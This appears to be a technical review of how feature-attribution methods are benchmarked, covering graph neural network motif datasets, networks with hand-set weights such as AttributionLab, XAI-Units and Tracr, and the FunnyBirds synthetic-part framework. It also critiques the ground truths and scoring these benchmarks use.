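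Another problem is a trivially correct explanation, which a method can find without using the model. In BA-Shapes, the correct edges for a house node are all close to it, so a method that marks the nearest edges does well. *Distill n' Explain* (2023) tested a similar comparator, which scores each node by the number of three-step walks that reach it from the node being explained, with less weight for walks through well-connected nodes. This comparator does not use the trained GNN, but it reached 99.9% accuracy on one of the standard datasets. Even a node's degree, the number of edges it has, nearly separates motif nodes from base nodes in most of the datasets, although not in Tree-Cycles.

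The GNN may also be weak, or may use something other than the motif. If only a tenth of the graphs contain a house, a GNN that always predicts "no house" is right 90% of the time, and no edge affects its output. Even a very accurate GNN may not have learned the exact motif. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) describes one that reached 99.64% accuracy on a motif dataset but also accepted wrong motifs. The network's design can also rule out the intended answer. In a two-layer GNN, for example, information that crosses the floor of a house cannot reach the top node, because that takes three layers. The ground truth still marks the floor edge as relevant.

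Finally, the graphs in one class may contain no evidence for their label, as with the missing red cube in the CLEVR-XAI questions. If the GNN predicts "no house" by default, no edge explains that prediction.

Faber and colleagues proposed three replacement tests. In the infection test, the GNN predicts how far each node is from the nearest infected node, and the correct explanation is the path between them. In the negative-evidence test, the GNN decides whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours, so each blue neighbour counts against the answer "red". In the third test, the GNN predicts which community a node belongs to.

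These tests reveal a weakness that the house motifs could not. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) reused the infection and negative-evidence tests and found that GNNExplainer cannot distinguish edges that count against a prediction from irrelevant edges, because its weights are never negative. But the new tests are not necessarily hard. FastDnX, a method from *Distill n' Explain* that explains a simple stand-in for the GNN, scored 94.0% on the community test and 99.5% on the negative-evidence test.

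### A triangle can do as well as a house

In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) tested whether a GNN needs the whole house. They trained a three-layer GNN on BA-Shapes and then gave it only part of the graph around a node. For shoulder nodes, the GNN predicted correctly in nearly all cases when given only the house, only the square or only the triangle, with about the same certainty each time. A method that marked only the triangle would therefore give a sufficient explanation but miss half of the house's six edges.

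The house barely reduced the GNN's uncertainty about top nodes. Himmelhuber and colleagues measured this uncertainty by the entropy of the GNN's output, which is higher when the prediction is less certain. The average entropy was 1.21 with the house and 1.25 with only the top node.

One proposal is to try several candidate motifs for each kind of node and use the one with the lowest entropy and the best accuracy as the ground truth. The ground truth would then depend on the model, but this could favour GNNExplainer, which chooses edges by minimising the same kind of entropy. Redundancy would also remain a problem, because if the square and the triangle are each sufficient, treating only one as correct penalises a method that finds the other.

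Their results for GNNExplainer also show how much the score depends on the measure and on the number of edges kept.

| Node explained | AUROC | AUC-PR | Recall, 6 edges kept | Recall, 20 edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of house | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Shoulder | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Bottom | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Ring (Tree-Cycles) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

AUROC is much higher than AUC-PR for the house motifs because few of the surrounding edges are relevant. Evaluators usually keep six edges because they know the motif has six, which a user with real data would not know.

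The six edges often failed to preserve the prediction. For top nodes, the GNN's prediction changed in 66% of cases when it received only the edges GNNExplainer selected. Over all of BA-Shapes, the prediction changed in 19% of cases for GNNExplainer, 18% for PGExplainer and 39% for CF-GNNExplainer. CF-GNNExplainer selects edges whose removal changes the prediction, and these need not be enough to produce it, so the 39% figure is not a fair criticism of the method.

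### GraphXAI

Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, designed ShapeGGen, a generator in their GraphXAI library, to avoid the faults that Faber and colleagues had listed. For its standard dataset, ShapeGGen builds about 1,200 small subgraphs, each around one house, and links them into a single graph of 13,150 nodes. It adds links so that every node has either one or two houses within one step, and the node's label indicates which. Because the GNN has to count houses, a second house is not redundant. The mask marks all house nodes within three steps, which is the range of the three-layer GNN.

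The design does not fully guarantee a unique answer. A node's label depends only on houses within one step, so a house three steps away may be in the mask but irrelevant to the label. ShapeGGen also gives each node 11 features, four of which correlate with the label. A GNN can get part of the answer from these features without counting houses, so the evidence is again redundant. The GNN can also count a house by detecting only part of it.

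Agarwal and colleagues tested eight attribution methods and random scores. They kept the top 25% of nodes and measured their IoU with the mask. When there were several valid answers, they used the one that matched best. They also measured unfaithfulness by giving the GNN only the selected nodes. Unfaithfulness is 0 if the output stays the same and approaches 1 as the output changes more. The last three columns of the table give the IoU on molecules.

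| Method | Houses, IoU | Houses, unfaithfulness | Benzene | MUTAG | Fluoride-carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.254 | 0.371 | 0.039 | 0.008 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.222 | 0.452 | 0.291 | 0.085 | 0.005 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.194 | 0.557 | 0.205 | 0.036 | 0.089 |
| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.557 | 0.169 | 0.046 | 0.079 |
| Gradient | 0.193 | 0.392 | 0.122 | 0.022 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.142 | 0.545 | 0.044 | 0.049 | 0.091 |
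| PGMExplainer | 0.133 | 0.541 | 0.154 | 0.042 | 0.078 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.534 | 0.129 | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Random | 0.148 | 0.579 | 0.108 | 0.044 | 0.087 |

When the methods scored nodes, SubgraphX, which searches for a connected subgraph with a high Shapley value, did best on the houses by both measures. GNNExplainer, whose paper introduced the house test, had a lower IoU than random scores. When the methods scored edges, SubgraphX again had the highest IoU, 0.271 against 0.135 for random scores, but also the highest unfaithfulness, 0.548 against 0.419. PGExplainer had the lowest unfaithfulness, 0.171, but its IoU was below that of random scores.

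Agarwal and colleagues also report that attribution methods fail when the ground truth is large, meaning a five-node house rather than a three-node triangle. Average unfaithfulness was 0.75 with houses and 60% lower with triangles. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem that the methods miss large motifs, because unfaithfulness does not measure whether a method found the motif. The two datasets also differed in other ways, such as the balance of the classes and how well the node features separated them. The unfaithfulness scores for houses in the table above average 0.48, not 0.75, although they come from the same dataset. A clearer test would vary only the motif size and report IoU.

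### Molecules with known substructures

Some chemistry datasets contain real graphs for which the answer is partly known. In the benzene dataset, molecules are labeled by whether they contain a benzene ring, and the ring is the ground truth. In the fluoride-carbonyl dataset, the label depends on whether a molecule contains both a fluoride atom and a carbonyl group (a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen atom). In MUTAG, molecules are labeled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. Agarwal and colleagues kept only the 1,768 of its 4,337 molecules whose labels matched the presence or absence of chemical groups known to be associated with mutations.

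No method worked well on all three datasets. SubgraphX scored highest on benzene and close to zero on fluoride-carbonyl. It searches for one connected piece, which is probably a poor fit for fluoride-carbonyl, where the correct answer can consist of two separate pieces. On MUTAG, only Grad-CAM was clearly better than random. The fixed cutoff accounts for some of the low scores on MUTAG. A MUTAG molecule has 29 atoms on average, so the top 25% is about seven atoms. If the correct answer is a nitro group of three atoms, even a perfect ranking gives an IoU of only 3/7, or 0.43.

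Integrated gradients had the lowest unfaithfulness on all three datasets but an IoU well below random on benzene. It may have found atoms outside the ring that the GNN uses, or it may have selected atoms that happen to keep the output stable in an incomplete molecule. The scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right. Redundancy can also make IoU misleading, even when several answers are accepted as valid. If a molecule has two benzene rings and each is a separate correct answer, a method that marks both gets an IoU of 0.5, even if the GNN uses both.

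### Checking the ground truth by retraining

Some researchers retrain the GNN to check whether the marked edges matter. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022) takes nodes that a GNN misclassifies, connects them to training nodes of the correct class, and retrains the GNN. It then tests whether attribution methods find the added edges, but only for nodes that the GNN now classifies correctly. Unlike a planted house motif, this provides evidence that the GNN uses the marked edges, because its prediction changed after they were added. But the GNN may not need all of them. If three of ten added edges were enough to change the prediction, a method that found exactly those three would have a recall of only 0.3.

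In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) delete the 10% of edges that an attribution method ranks highest, continue training the GNN on the reduced graphs, and measure its accuracy on reduced test graphs. They repeat this for larger fractions, up to 90%. If accuracy falls, the deleted edges carried information that the GNN could not recover from the rest. Without the additional training, accuracy could also fall because graphs with missing edges are off-distribution inputs. Networks with hand-set weights can help to isolate this effect.

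The evaluation compares the attribution methods with three other rankings. Truth ranks the ground-truth edges first, Inverse ranks them last, and Random ignores the graph. On a dataset in which each graph contains a house or a grid, removing the top 10% of edges and then training the model further sharply reduced accuracy for Truth but did not change it for Inverse. Without the additional training, accuracy fell for Inverse too, although the deleted edges were irrelevant.

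The true explanation thus passed this test on all five datasets with a ground truth, including MUTAG and benzene. It did much worse on the usual faithfulness measure, which compares outputs without retraining: Truth scored only about 0.5 out of 1 on every dataset except benzene. On a dataset of handwritten digits converted to graphs, Inverse had the best faithfulness score.

However, on all datasets except benzene, Random lowered accuracy about as much as Truth. This happens because random deletion often breaks the motif. Deleting 20% of edges at random removes at least one of a house's six edges in 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%, of cases. A method that marks the wrong region leaves the motif whole, so it can score worse than Random.

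This may help explain why Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, occlusion and PGExplainer did no better than Random, while GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer were competitive with Truth. Amara and colleagues note that their results contradict GraphXAI's, in which Grad-CAM had the second-highest IoU on houses and GNNExplainer the lowest. They consider gradient-based methods uninformative. But GraphXAI's scores for houses come from node classification, whereas GInX-Eval uses graph classification and measures what a retrained network can still learn, so the two evaluations could lead to different conclusions about which edges the original network used.

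GInX-Eval also cannot detect a ground truth that is too large. Deleting a whole house also deletes its triangle, so Truth would pass even if the GNN used only the triangle. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) includes the complementary test, which trains a GNN on the explanations alone and checks whether it recovers the original predictions. The triangle could pass that test if it is sufficient, but the house could pass too, so the test alone does not identify the smallest sufficient explanation.

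### Graph benchmarks since 2025

Researchers know about these faults, but newer benchmarks have only partly removed them. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022; journal version January 2025) compared ten attribution methods on eight GNN designs and six synthetic datasets. It still called for a review of the well-known datasets to check for shortcuts and make sure the ground truth is minimal.

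Tortorella (2025) addresses the problem of motifs that a GNN cannot recognise with OpenGraphXAI, a collection of 15 datasets of real molecules, with code to generate more than 2,000 others. The procedure searches the molecules for patterns that distinguish the classes, rather than planting a motif. It uses the Weisfeiler–Leman algorithm, which gives every node a colour and repeatedly updates it based on the colours of the node's neighbours. Standard GNNs cannot distinguish two graphs if this algorithm cannot. For example, if all nodes start with the same features, neither can tell a six-node ring from two separate triangles, because every node has two neighbours in both cases. OpenGraphXAI chooses patterns that the algorithm can detect, which ensures that a GNN can learn them.

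A GNN that can learn a pattern does not necessarily use it, so Tortorella calls the patterns proxy explanations. A molecule may contain redundant evidence, meaning several patterns that each reveal its class, and the trained GNN may rely on any of them. The size of the collection is still an improvement, because a quirk of one dataset is less likely to make a method come first on many.

Redundancy is also a problem for GNNs that explain their own predictions by selecting a subgraph and predicting from it alone. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) shows that popular designs implicitly favour the smallest subgraph sufficient for the prediction. In a molecule with two benzene rings, they might mark only one. The explanation would be sufficient, but a user could not tell from it that removing the marked ring would leave the prediction unchanged.

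Node degree also remains a shortcut. *PATTERN Can Be Solved from Memory* (2026) examines a popular benchmark in which a GNN has to find the nodes of a planted subgraph. The benchmark tests GNNs rather than attributions, but it has the same structure as the house datasets. A logistic regression given only each node's degree scored 85.2 out of 100, and the best predictor without information about which pattern was present scored about 86. CKGConv scored three to four points lower on unfamiliar patterns than on familiar ones of similar size, and GRIT scored about one point lower, so both of these advanced GNNs had partly memorised the training patterns. A network that relies on degree uses every edge at a node, including edges that lead out of the pattern. If an attribution highlighted those outside edges, a ground-truth mask of the pattern's own edges would count them as errors.

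## Networks whose weights are set by hand

Shortcuts such as node degree are hard to rule out because several models usually fit the data equally well, which is known as the Rashomon effect. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example, the models x₁, x₂ and 3x₁ − 2x₂ return the same outputs on all the data, but each has a different correct attribution.

Zhang and colleagues produced the effect in a neural network trained on just two images. One has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge. The other has a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The trained network classified both images correctly. The researchers then made two versions of each image, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network classified both edge objects correctly but only one of the two central objects, which is no better than guessing.

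They conclude that the network did not use the centre at all. The test doesn't quite prove this, because a central object could have shifted the output without changing the predicted class. Training on only two images also does little to make a network use both objects. Still, a benchmark that marked both objects as relevant because the network was 100% accurate would have penalised an attribution for correctly describing the network.

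Setting a network's weights by hand leaves one known model to explain, although someone still has to decide how to divide the credit for its output among the input features.

### A network that counts coloured pixels

In the main task of AttributionLab, the network has to name the most common non-background colour in an image. Each image has a dark grey background and four patches, each with its own colour. About half the pixels inside a patch have that colour, and the rest match the background.

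The network consists mainly of ReLUs, units that return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Three ReLUs can test whether a whole number x is greater than i:

above(x, i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

Two such tests can detect one particular number n:

equals(x, n) = ReLU(above(x, n − 1) − above(x, n))

For example, a detector for 5 returns 1 when x is 5, because above(5, 4) = ReLU(1 − 0) = 1 and above(5, 5) = ReLU(0 − 0) = 0. It returns 0 when x is 6, because above(6, 4) = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 and above(6, 5) = ReLU(1 − 0) = 1.

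A colour consists of three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The detector for the orange (255, 127, 0) is

ReLU(equals(r, 255) + equals(g, 127) + equals(b, 0) − 2)

An exact match gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. If the blue value is 1 instead of 0, the result is 1 + 1 + 0 − 2 = 0.

Convolutional layers then count the detections of each colour. In the simplest version, every weight is 1. In the default version, several filters have uneven weights that add up to 1 at every position, such as 0.7 in one filter and 0.3 in another. This makes the layer look more like a trained one, but it still counts exactly. Finally, a softmax turns the four counts into probabilities.

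Zhang and colleagues list two properties of this design. Sensitivity means that adding or removing any relevant pixel changes the output, and symmetry means that every relevant pixel changes it equally. They therefore give a ground truth of 1 to every pixel of the most common colour, −1 to every pixel of the other three colours and 0 to the background.

Symmetry holds for the counts but not for the probabilities. For example, if an image has 12 pixels of the winning colour, 10 of a second colour and 5 of a third, a softmax over the raw counts gives the winning colour a probability of 0.880.

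| Pixel replaced by background | Change in the winner's probability | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Winning colour | −0.150 | 1 |
| Second colour | +0.072 | −1 |
| Third colour | +0.0004 | −1 |

A pixel of the second colour affects the probability about 160 times as much as one of the third, but both have a ground truth of −1. A method that measured this effect exactly would be penalised for reporting the difference.

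The network also has extra channels that imitate the erratic behaviour of trained networks on off-distribution inputs. These channels switch on for any colour other than the background and the four target colours, and random connections carry their signal into the counts.

### What passing and failing mean

A method passes the faithfulness test if its soft F1 is at least 0.5. A single failure shows that a method is not faithful to every network, but a method that passes on one network may still fail on another.

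The threshold is lenient when much of the image is relevant. A map that gives every pixel the same score has perfect recall and a precision of p, the share of the image that is relevant. Its F1 is 2p/(1 + p), which reaches 0.5 when a third of the image is relevant.

DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, was good at finding the coloured pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It sometimes gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of the same colour. So its score was high when the researchers ignored signs and low when they scored positive and negative pixels separately.

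LIME's result depended on how the researchers divided the image into superpixels, because LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score. Two common segmentation algorithms gave noticeably different results, and a newer one, the Segment Anything Model, did much better than either. Even a superpixel that fits the winning patch perfectly is about half background, which limits precision to about 0.5 and F1 to about 0.67. LIME still had the highest F1 for positive pixels among eight methods.

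Integrated gradients and occlusion passed only when their baseline was the true background, whose three colour values are all 20. The usual black baseline looks almost the same but switches on the extra channels, and with it integrated gradients gave the background random positive and negative scores. With the true baseline, integrated gradients gives every background pixel a score of exactly zero. Occlusion also improved, but it still blurred its scores because it covered blocks of 5 × 5 pixels at a time.

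The failure with a black baseline may not mean that the map misdescribes the network. Changing the background from black to dark grey alters the output, so the background should get some of the credit for that change. The test still shows that a user who picks black because it looks neutral can get a misleading map.

Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop found most of the positive pixels but none of the negative ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that these methods usually start from the score before the softmax, which here is the count for one colour. That count doesn't depend on the other colours, so a method for explaining it should ignore them.

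### Removal tests on unfamiliar inputs

Without ground truth, researchers often test an attribution by changing pixels and watching the output. Deletion blackens pixels in order of importance and measures how quickly the predicted class loses probability. Insertion adds pixels to a black canvas and measures how quickly the probability rises. Sensitivity-N changes N random pixels at a time and correlates the change in output with their total attribution.

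All three can wrongly count a network's reaction to an unfamiliar input as evidence of importance. The extra channels in AttributionLab make this certain, because blackening a background pixel switches them on and so can change the output, even though it removes no target colour.

Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by each test and by F1 against the ground truth. They report how well the rankings agreed with and without erratic outputs on unseen colours. The last two columns give the same measure, Spearman's rank correlation, recalculated from the ranks printed in the paper. The recalculated values do not match the reported figures.

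| Test | Reported, without erratic outputs | Reported, with | From printed ranks, without | From printed ranks, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.76 | −0.36 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.67 | −0.19 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.02 |

Agreement falls for every test in both versions, but the erratic outputs may not be the main cause. Deletion ranked the eight methods in the same order under both conditions, so the whole drop in its correlation with F1 came from a change in the F1 ranking. The researchers calculated F1 from the positive pixels in one condition and from all relevant pixels in the other. IBA, which never gives negative scores, ranked second when F1 was based on positive pixels and last when it was based on all relevant pixels.

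The two conditions are also hard to distinguish. According to an appendix, the network without erratic outputs still has extra channels in its colour detector, and the correlations do not improve significantly. According to the main text, the same figures are evidence of a substantial effect. With only eight methods, a few changes in rank can change a correlation greatly.

In a simpler task, the network counts white pixels on a black background and returns the remainder after dividing the count by 30. Blackening a white pixel produces a familiar input, and the correlations were 0.94, 0.98 and 1.00. However, AttributionLab adapted the tests for this task to count how many relevant pixels they had changed, which makes them almost the same as the ground truth. The paper shows that unfamiliar inputs can mislead a removal test, but it does not reliably estimate how much they change the rankings.

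### Unit tests for attribution methods

Programmers use unit tests to check one small function at a time. *XAI-Units* tests attributions in the same way, using small networks that each have one kind of behaviour. In one test, one feature cancels another, as when a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature uninformative about a patient's risk.

Suppose the first feature adds 3 to the output and the second cancels that contribution. The benchmark's ground truth is 3 for the first feature and −3 for the second. Exact Shapley values with a zero baseline are 1.5 and −1.5, because they average over both orderings of the features, and the first feature adds 3 only when it comes before the second. The benchmark therefore penalises correct Shapley values.

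Another test covers features for which zero is meaningful, such as a heart rate of 0. The benchmark's stated aim is for such a feature to receive a non-zero attribution. But its ground truth is the change in output when the feature is set to zero, and nothing changes if the feature is already zero. A method therefore scores well by giving the feature zero attribution, which is the error the test was meant to detect.

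The test for OR gates has a better reference answer. *XAI-Units* compares the input with an all-false baseline and divides the change in output equally among the inputs that differ. Removing one input at a time would give every input a score of zero when several are true.

The benchmark's most practical result concerns the version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a popular attribution library. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its value for a baseline input and passes the differences back to the features. In one test network, some features add the same amount to the score of every class. They cannot affect the probabilities after the softmax, so their attributions should be zero. Captum's version had an average error of 62.9, while every other method tested had an error of zero.

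The DeepLIFT paper recommends a correction for explaining the scores before the softmax, which subtracts each feature's average contribution over all classes from its contribution to each class. If a feature adds 3 to every class, its corrected contribution is 3 − 3 = 0. Captum applied the correction when explaining the probabilities after the softmax, but not when explaining the scores before the softmax. Explaining the scores without the correction reduced the error to 0.99, and adding the correction reduced it to zero.

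### Gates, rules and compiled programs

In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) built an image classifier from logic gates. With inputs of 0 or 1, a unit with weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −1 acts as an AND gate, because it returns 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 only if both inputs are on. Changing the bias to 0 and capping the output at 1 makes it an OR gate, and a weight of −1 with a bias of 1 makes a NOT gate. The first layers detect small patterns, and the later layers check whether a pattern is present or absent at particular positions.

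Integrated gradients scored highest of 14 methods, with 0.94 out of 1 when signs counted. Input times gradient came next with 0.90, and LIME came last with 0.41. The top two methods had an advantage because, for patterns that support the answer, the ground truth is the product of the detector's weights and the pixel values, which is close to the definition of input times gradient.

A method that reports no negative pixels gets a perfect precision of 1 for them. As a result, Grad-CAM scored higher than Guided Backprop on negative pixels overall, 0.59 to 0.52, although it found hardly any of them.

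Other failures are easier to trace to the methods. Grad-CAM highlighted every copy of a pattern, including copies at positions that the later layers ignore, because it gives each feature map a single weight for the whole image. No method fully explained the class defined by missing patterns, a weakness that Hesse and colleagues also found in trained networks. *BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027), presented in August 2026, adds a hand-designed vision transformer to the benchmark and again reports both failures.

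For text, Hao (2020) had earlier set the weights of four networks by hand in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*. The networks solve tasks on strings of symbols. In one task, the answer is "true" if the string contains one of four pairs, such as an a with a b somewhere after it. For the string "aacb", Hao counts both a's and the b as relevant. All five attribution methods tested produced some heatmaps that Hao considered wrong.

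One of the networks for this task counts how many "b"s have an earlier "a". Deleting either "a" from "aacb" leaves that count at 1, so a method that measures the effect of single deletions would correctly score both "a"s as zero. As with the OR gate, complete knowledge of the network doesn't determine how to treat redundant evidence.

A second network solves the same task by moving between a fixed set of states, and its heatmaps sometimes differed from the first network's. In theory, gradient-based methods give the same result for any two networks that compute the same function. These two networks agree on every string, but gradients depend on how the output changes at inputs between valid strings, where the networks can differ.

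Guidotti's rule-based classifiers do not use neural networks. A rule such as "approve if income is above 30,000 and debt is below 5,000" shows which features it uses. Brandt and colleagues note that Guidotti's collection also includes an image classifier, but it is linear.

Writing weights by hand soon becomes impractical for a large network. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automated the work with a compiler that translates short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One program calculates, at each position, the fraction of symbols so far that are x. For "xacx", the final output is 2/4. Changing either x to another letter lowers it to 1/4, so each x has an importance of 1/4 by that comparison. Deleting the first x instead lowers the output only to 1/3.

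Lindner and colleagues name gradient-based attribution among the methods that researchers could test on compiled transformers, but they did not run such a test. Their experiments examine how a network stores several variables in a small number of dimensions.

### Do hand-set weights resemble trained ones?

The main objection to all these benchmarks is that training would not produce such networks. AttributionLab's number detector shows how unusual hand-set weights can be. The detector for 5 rises linearly from 0 at x = 4 to 1 at x = 5, then falls back to 0 at x = 6. Every matching value therefore lies on a peak, where the slope is 1 on one side and −1 on the other. Common software sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, so the computed gradient at the peak is 1. A gradient method's good score may depend on this convention.

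*XAI-Units* provides direct evidence, because it also trained ordinary networks on the same tasks. These are some of the average errors.

| Test | Method | Hand-set network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling features | Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Cancelling features | Sampled Shapley values | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| OR gate | Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| OR gate | Input times gradient | 3.287 | 0.066 |
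| Features shared by all classes | DeepLIFT in Captum | 62.9 | 0.002 |

On cancelling features, sampled Shapley values were clearly more accurate than integrated gradients in the hand-set network but about equally accurate in the trained one. *XAI-Units* suggests that the hand-set network cancels a feature in a single hidden unit, which then passes back no gradient, while a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units. If so, the hand-set network exaggerates a real weakness of integrated gradients. Errors for trained networks are still measured against the intended formula, so they also include the networks' own mistakes in learning it.

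Hand-set networks do better in the last row. An extreme case with an exact answer is more useful for finding a programming error than a realistic one. The fault in Captum was obvious in the hand-set network but almost invisible in the trained ones.

The objection is stronger for someone choosing a method. A failure on one artificial network refutes a claim about all networks, but most users need a method that works on trained networks. The failure matters to them if its cause also occurs in those networks. Zhang and colleagues looked for this in VGG16, a standard network trained on photographs, and found that changing the baseline of integrated gradients changed which objects the map highlighted. Sensitivity to the baseline is therefore not limited to networks with hand-set weights, but VGG16 has no known correct attribution against which to judge the maps.

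Partial training can also make a compiled network more realistic. Lindner and colleagues froze the compiled weights and trained only a projection that compresses the variables into fewer dimensions, so that some variables have to share dimensions, as they are thought to do in large language models. The compressed network only approximates the original program, so the known answer becomes approximate too. Intervening on a fully trained network avoids hand-set weights, but it requires inputs that still resemble the training data after parts of them are removed.

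## Synthetic objects whose parts can be removed

Erasing part of a photograph leaves a hole unlike anything in a network's training images. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoid this by drawing birds from separate parts. To remove a beak, they draw the same bird again without one, so the picture shows whatever was behind it. They then measure how far a trained network's output falls.

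### How FunnyBirds measures importance

Each bird has a beak, eyes, feet, a tail and wings on a neutral body. There are 4 kinds of beak, 3 of eyes, 4 of feet, 9 of tail and 6 of wings, which makes 2,592 combinations. Hesse and colleagues chose 50 of these at random as classes and generated 50,000 training images and 500 test images, varying the viewpoint, the lighting and the objects in the background. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly.

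The researchers remove between zero and five parts at random in half of the training images. A bird without a tail may fit several classes, so the network learns to divide its prediction equally among all classes that have the remaining parts. The network has therefore already been trained on birds with missing parts when the researchers later measure the tail's importance.

The measurement also needs no assumption about what the network learned. If a network ignores beaks, removing the beak leaves the output unchanged, so the beak's true importance is zero.

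To score a heatmap, Hesse and colleagues add up the attribution inside each part. They compare the resulting order of the five parts with the order of the five falls in output:

single deletion = ½ + ½ × (average Spearman correlation)

Random attributions score 0.5 on average. Four further tests use only a list of the parts that an explanation marks as important:

- The marked parts should include a set of parts that is enough to identify the class.
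- Keeping only the marked parts should leave the prediction unchanged.
- Removing the marked parts should change the prediction.
- The explanation should not mark parts or background objects whose removal lowers the output by less than 5%.

These four tests make up a completeness score. Hesse and colleagues also test what they call contrastivity. They choose two other classes, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird, and compute an explanation for each. The pair that a class shares with the bird should get more attribution in the explanation for that class than in the explanation for the other. The overall score is the average of completeness, single deletion and contrastivity.

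Two of the tests rely on how the designers built the classes, but both also select images based on the network's behaviour. The test for a sufficient set of parts leaves out images that the network misclassified. The contrastivity test uses only images in which removing a class's own pair lowers that class's output more than removing the other pair does.

### What the birds revealed

The table gives the single deletion score, then the overall score, for two convolutional networks and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16).

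| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.59 / 0.81 | 0.65 / 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 / 0.86 | 0.55 / 0.69 | 0.70 / 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.56 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Input times gradient | 0.55 / 0.69 | 0.54 / 0.64 | 0.51 / 0.57 |

Integrated gradients has the best overall average of the methods that work with any of these networks, but its lead comes from the completeness and contrastivity tests. On single deletion, the only test that ranks all five parts by importance, RISE averages 0.69, Grad-CAM 0.67 and integrated gradients 0.64. The scores for ResNet-50 are barely above chance, since a score of 0.59 corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.18. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the methods tend to find the important areas but cannot reliably measure how important each one is, or that a heatmap is too simple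 a description of the network.

BagNet had the highest overall score, 0.90. This network processes small patches of the image separately and adds up the results, so a heatmap of each patch's contribution suits it.

Two of the published low scores are misleading. LIME scored about 0.30 overall on every network, although its completeness was between 0.86 and 0.91, because the framework treats its output as a yes/no map. Single deletion and contrastivity are undefined for such a map, and the framework counts them as zero.

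The other low score belongs to ProtoPNet, a network that explains its answers by comparing image patches with learned examples. Its published single deletion score was 0.24, far below chance. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, traced this to an error in the benchmark's code, and the corrected score is 0.75. The two scores add up to almost 1, as they would if the error had reversed a sign. Replacing ProtoPNet's bounding boxes with its more detailed similarity maps raised the score to 0.83.

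*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) reproduced the published single deletion scores for RISE to within 0.005. It also removed parts in two other ways, by filling the gap from the surrounding pixels and by covering the part with background texture. Effect sizes under the standard removal had an average rank correlation of only 0.32 with those under the two alternatives, so a part's importance depends heavily on the removal method. This is not a strong objection to FunnyBirds, because the network never saw filled or textured gaps in training and may respond to them erratically.

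Researchers still use the benchmark for new attribution methods, including *ConEx* (2026) and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026).

### When either part is enough

Removing one part at a time misses redundant evidence. If a network outputs 1 for a bird with a certain beak or a certain tail, and the bird has both, each part scores zero, although removing them together lowers the output to 0.

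The next example adds a third part to show how this affects a score. The output increases by 0.9 if the object has the beak, the tail, or both, and by 0.1 if it has the eyes.

| Part | Fall when removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0 | 0.45 |
| Tail | 0 | 0.45 |
| Eyes | 0.1 | 0.1 |

According to single removal, the eyes are the most important part. The Shapley values put the parts in the reverse order, so a method that computed these values perfectly would have a rank correlation of −1 and a single deletion score of 0.

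Parts that work only in combination cause the opposite error. If the beak and tail together add 0.6 but neither adds anything alone, and the eyes add 0.4, single removal gives importances of 0.6 for the beak, 0.6 for the tail and 0.4 for the eyes, which sum to 1.6 for an output of 1. The Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which again reverses the order.

Redundant parts are probably common in FunnyBirds, as they are in graphs with two copies of a motif. The dataset uses only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so few classes share four parts. If classes are drawn at random, the other four parts still identify the class about 86% of the time when the tail is removed and about 96% when the eyes are removed. In those cases the training label stays the same, so an ideal network would give the class the same probability with or without the part.

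Hesse and colleagues measure the class's pre-softmax score, which can fall even when the class's probability doesn't. But training doesn't determine how far the score falls, because adding the same number to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two networks with identical predictions can therefore have different "true" importances.

Tests that remove several parts together partly correct this problem. In the beak-or-tail example, an explanation that marks only the beak fails when the evaluator removes the beak, because the tail still supports the prediction, while an explanation that marks both parts passes. However, the test for unimportant parts removes parts one at a time, so it treats both the beak and the tail as unimportant and penalises the explanation that marked them.

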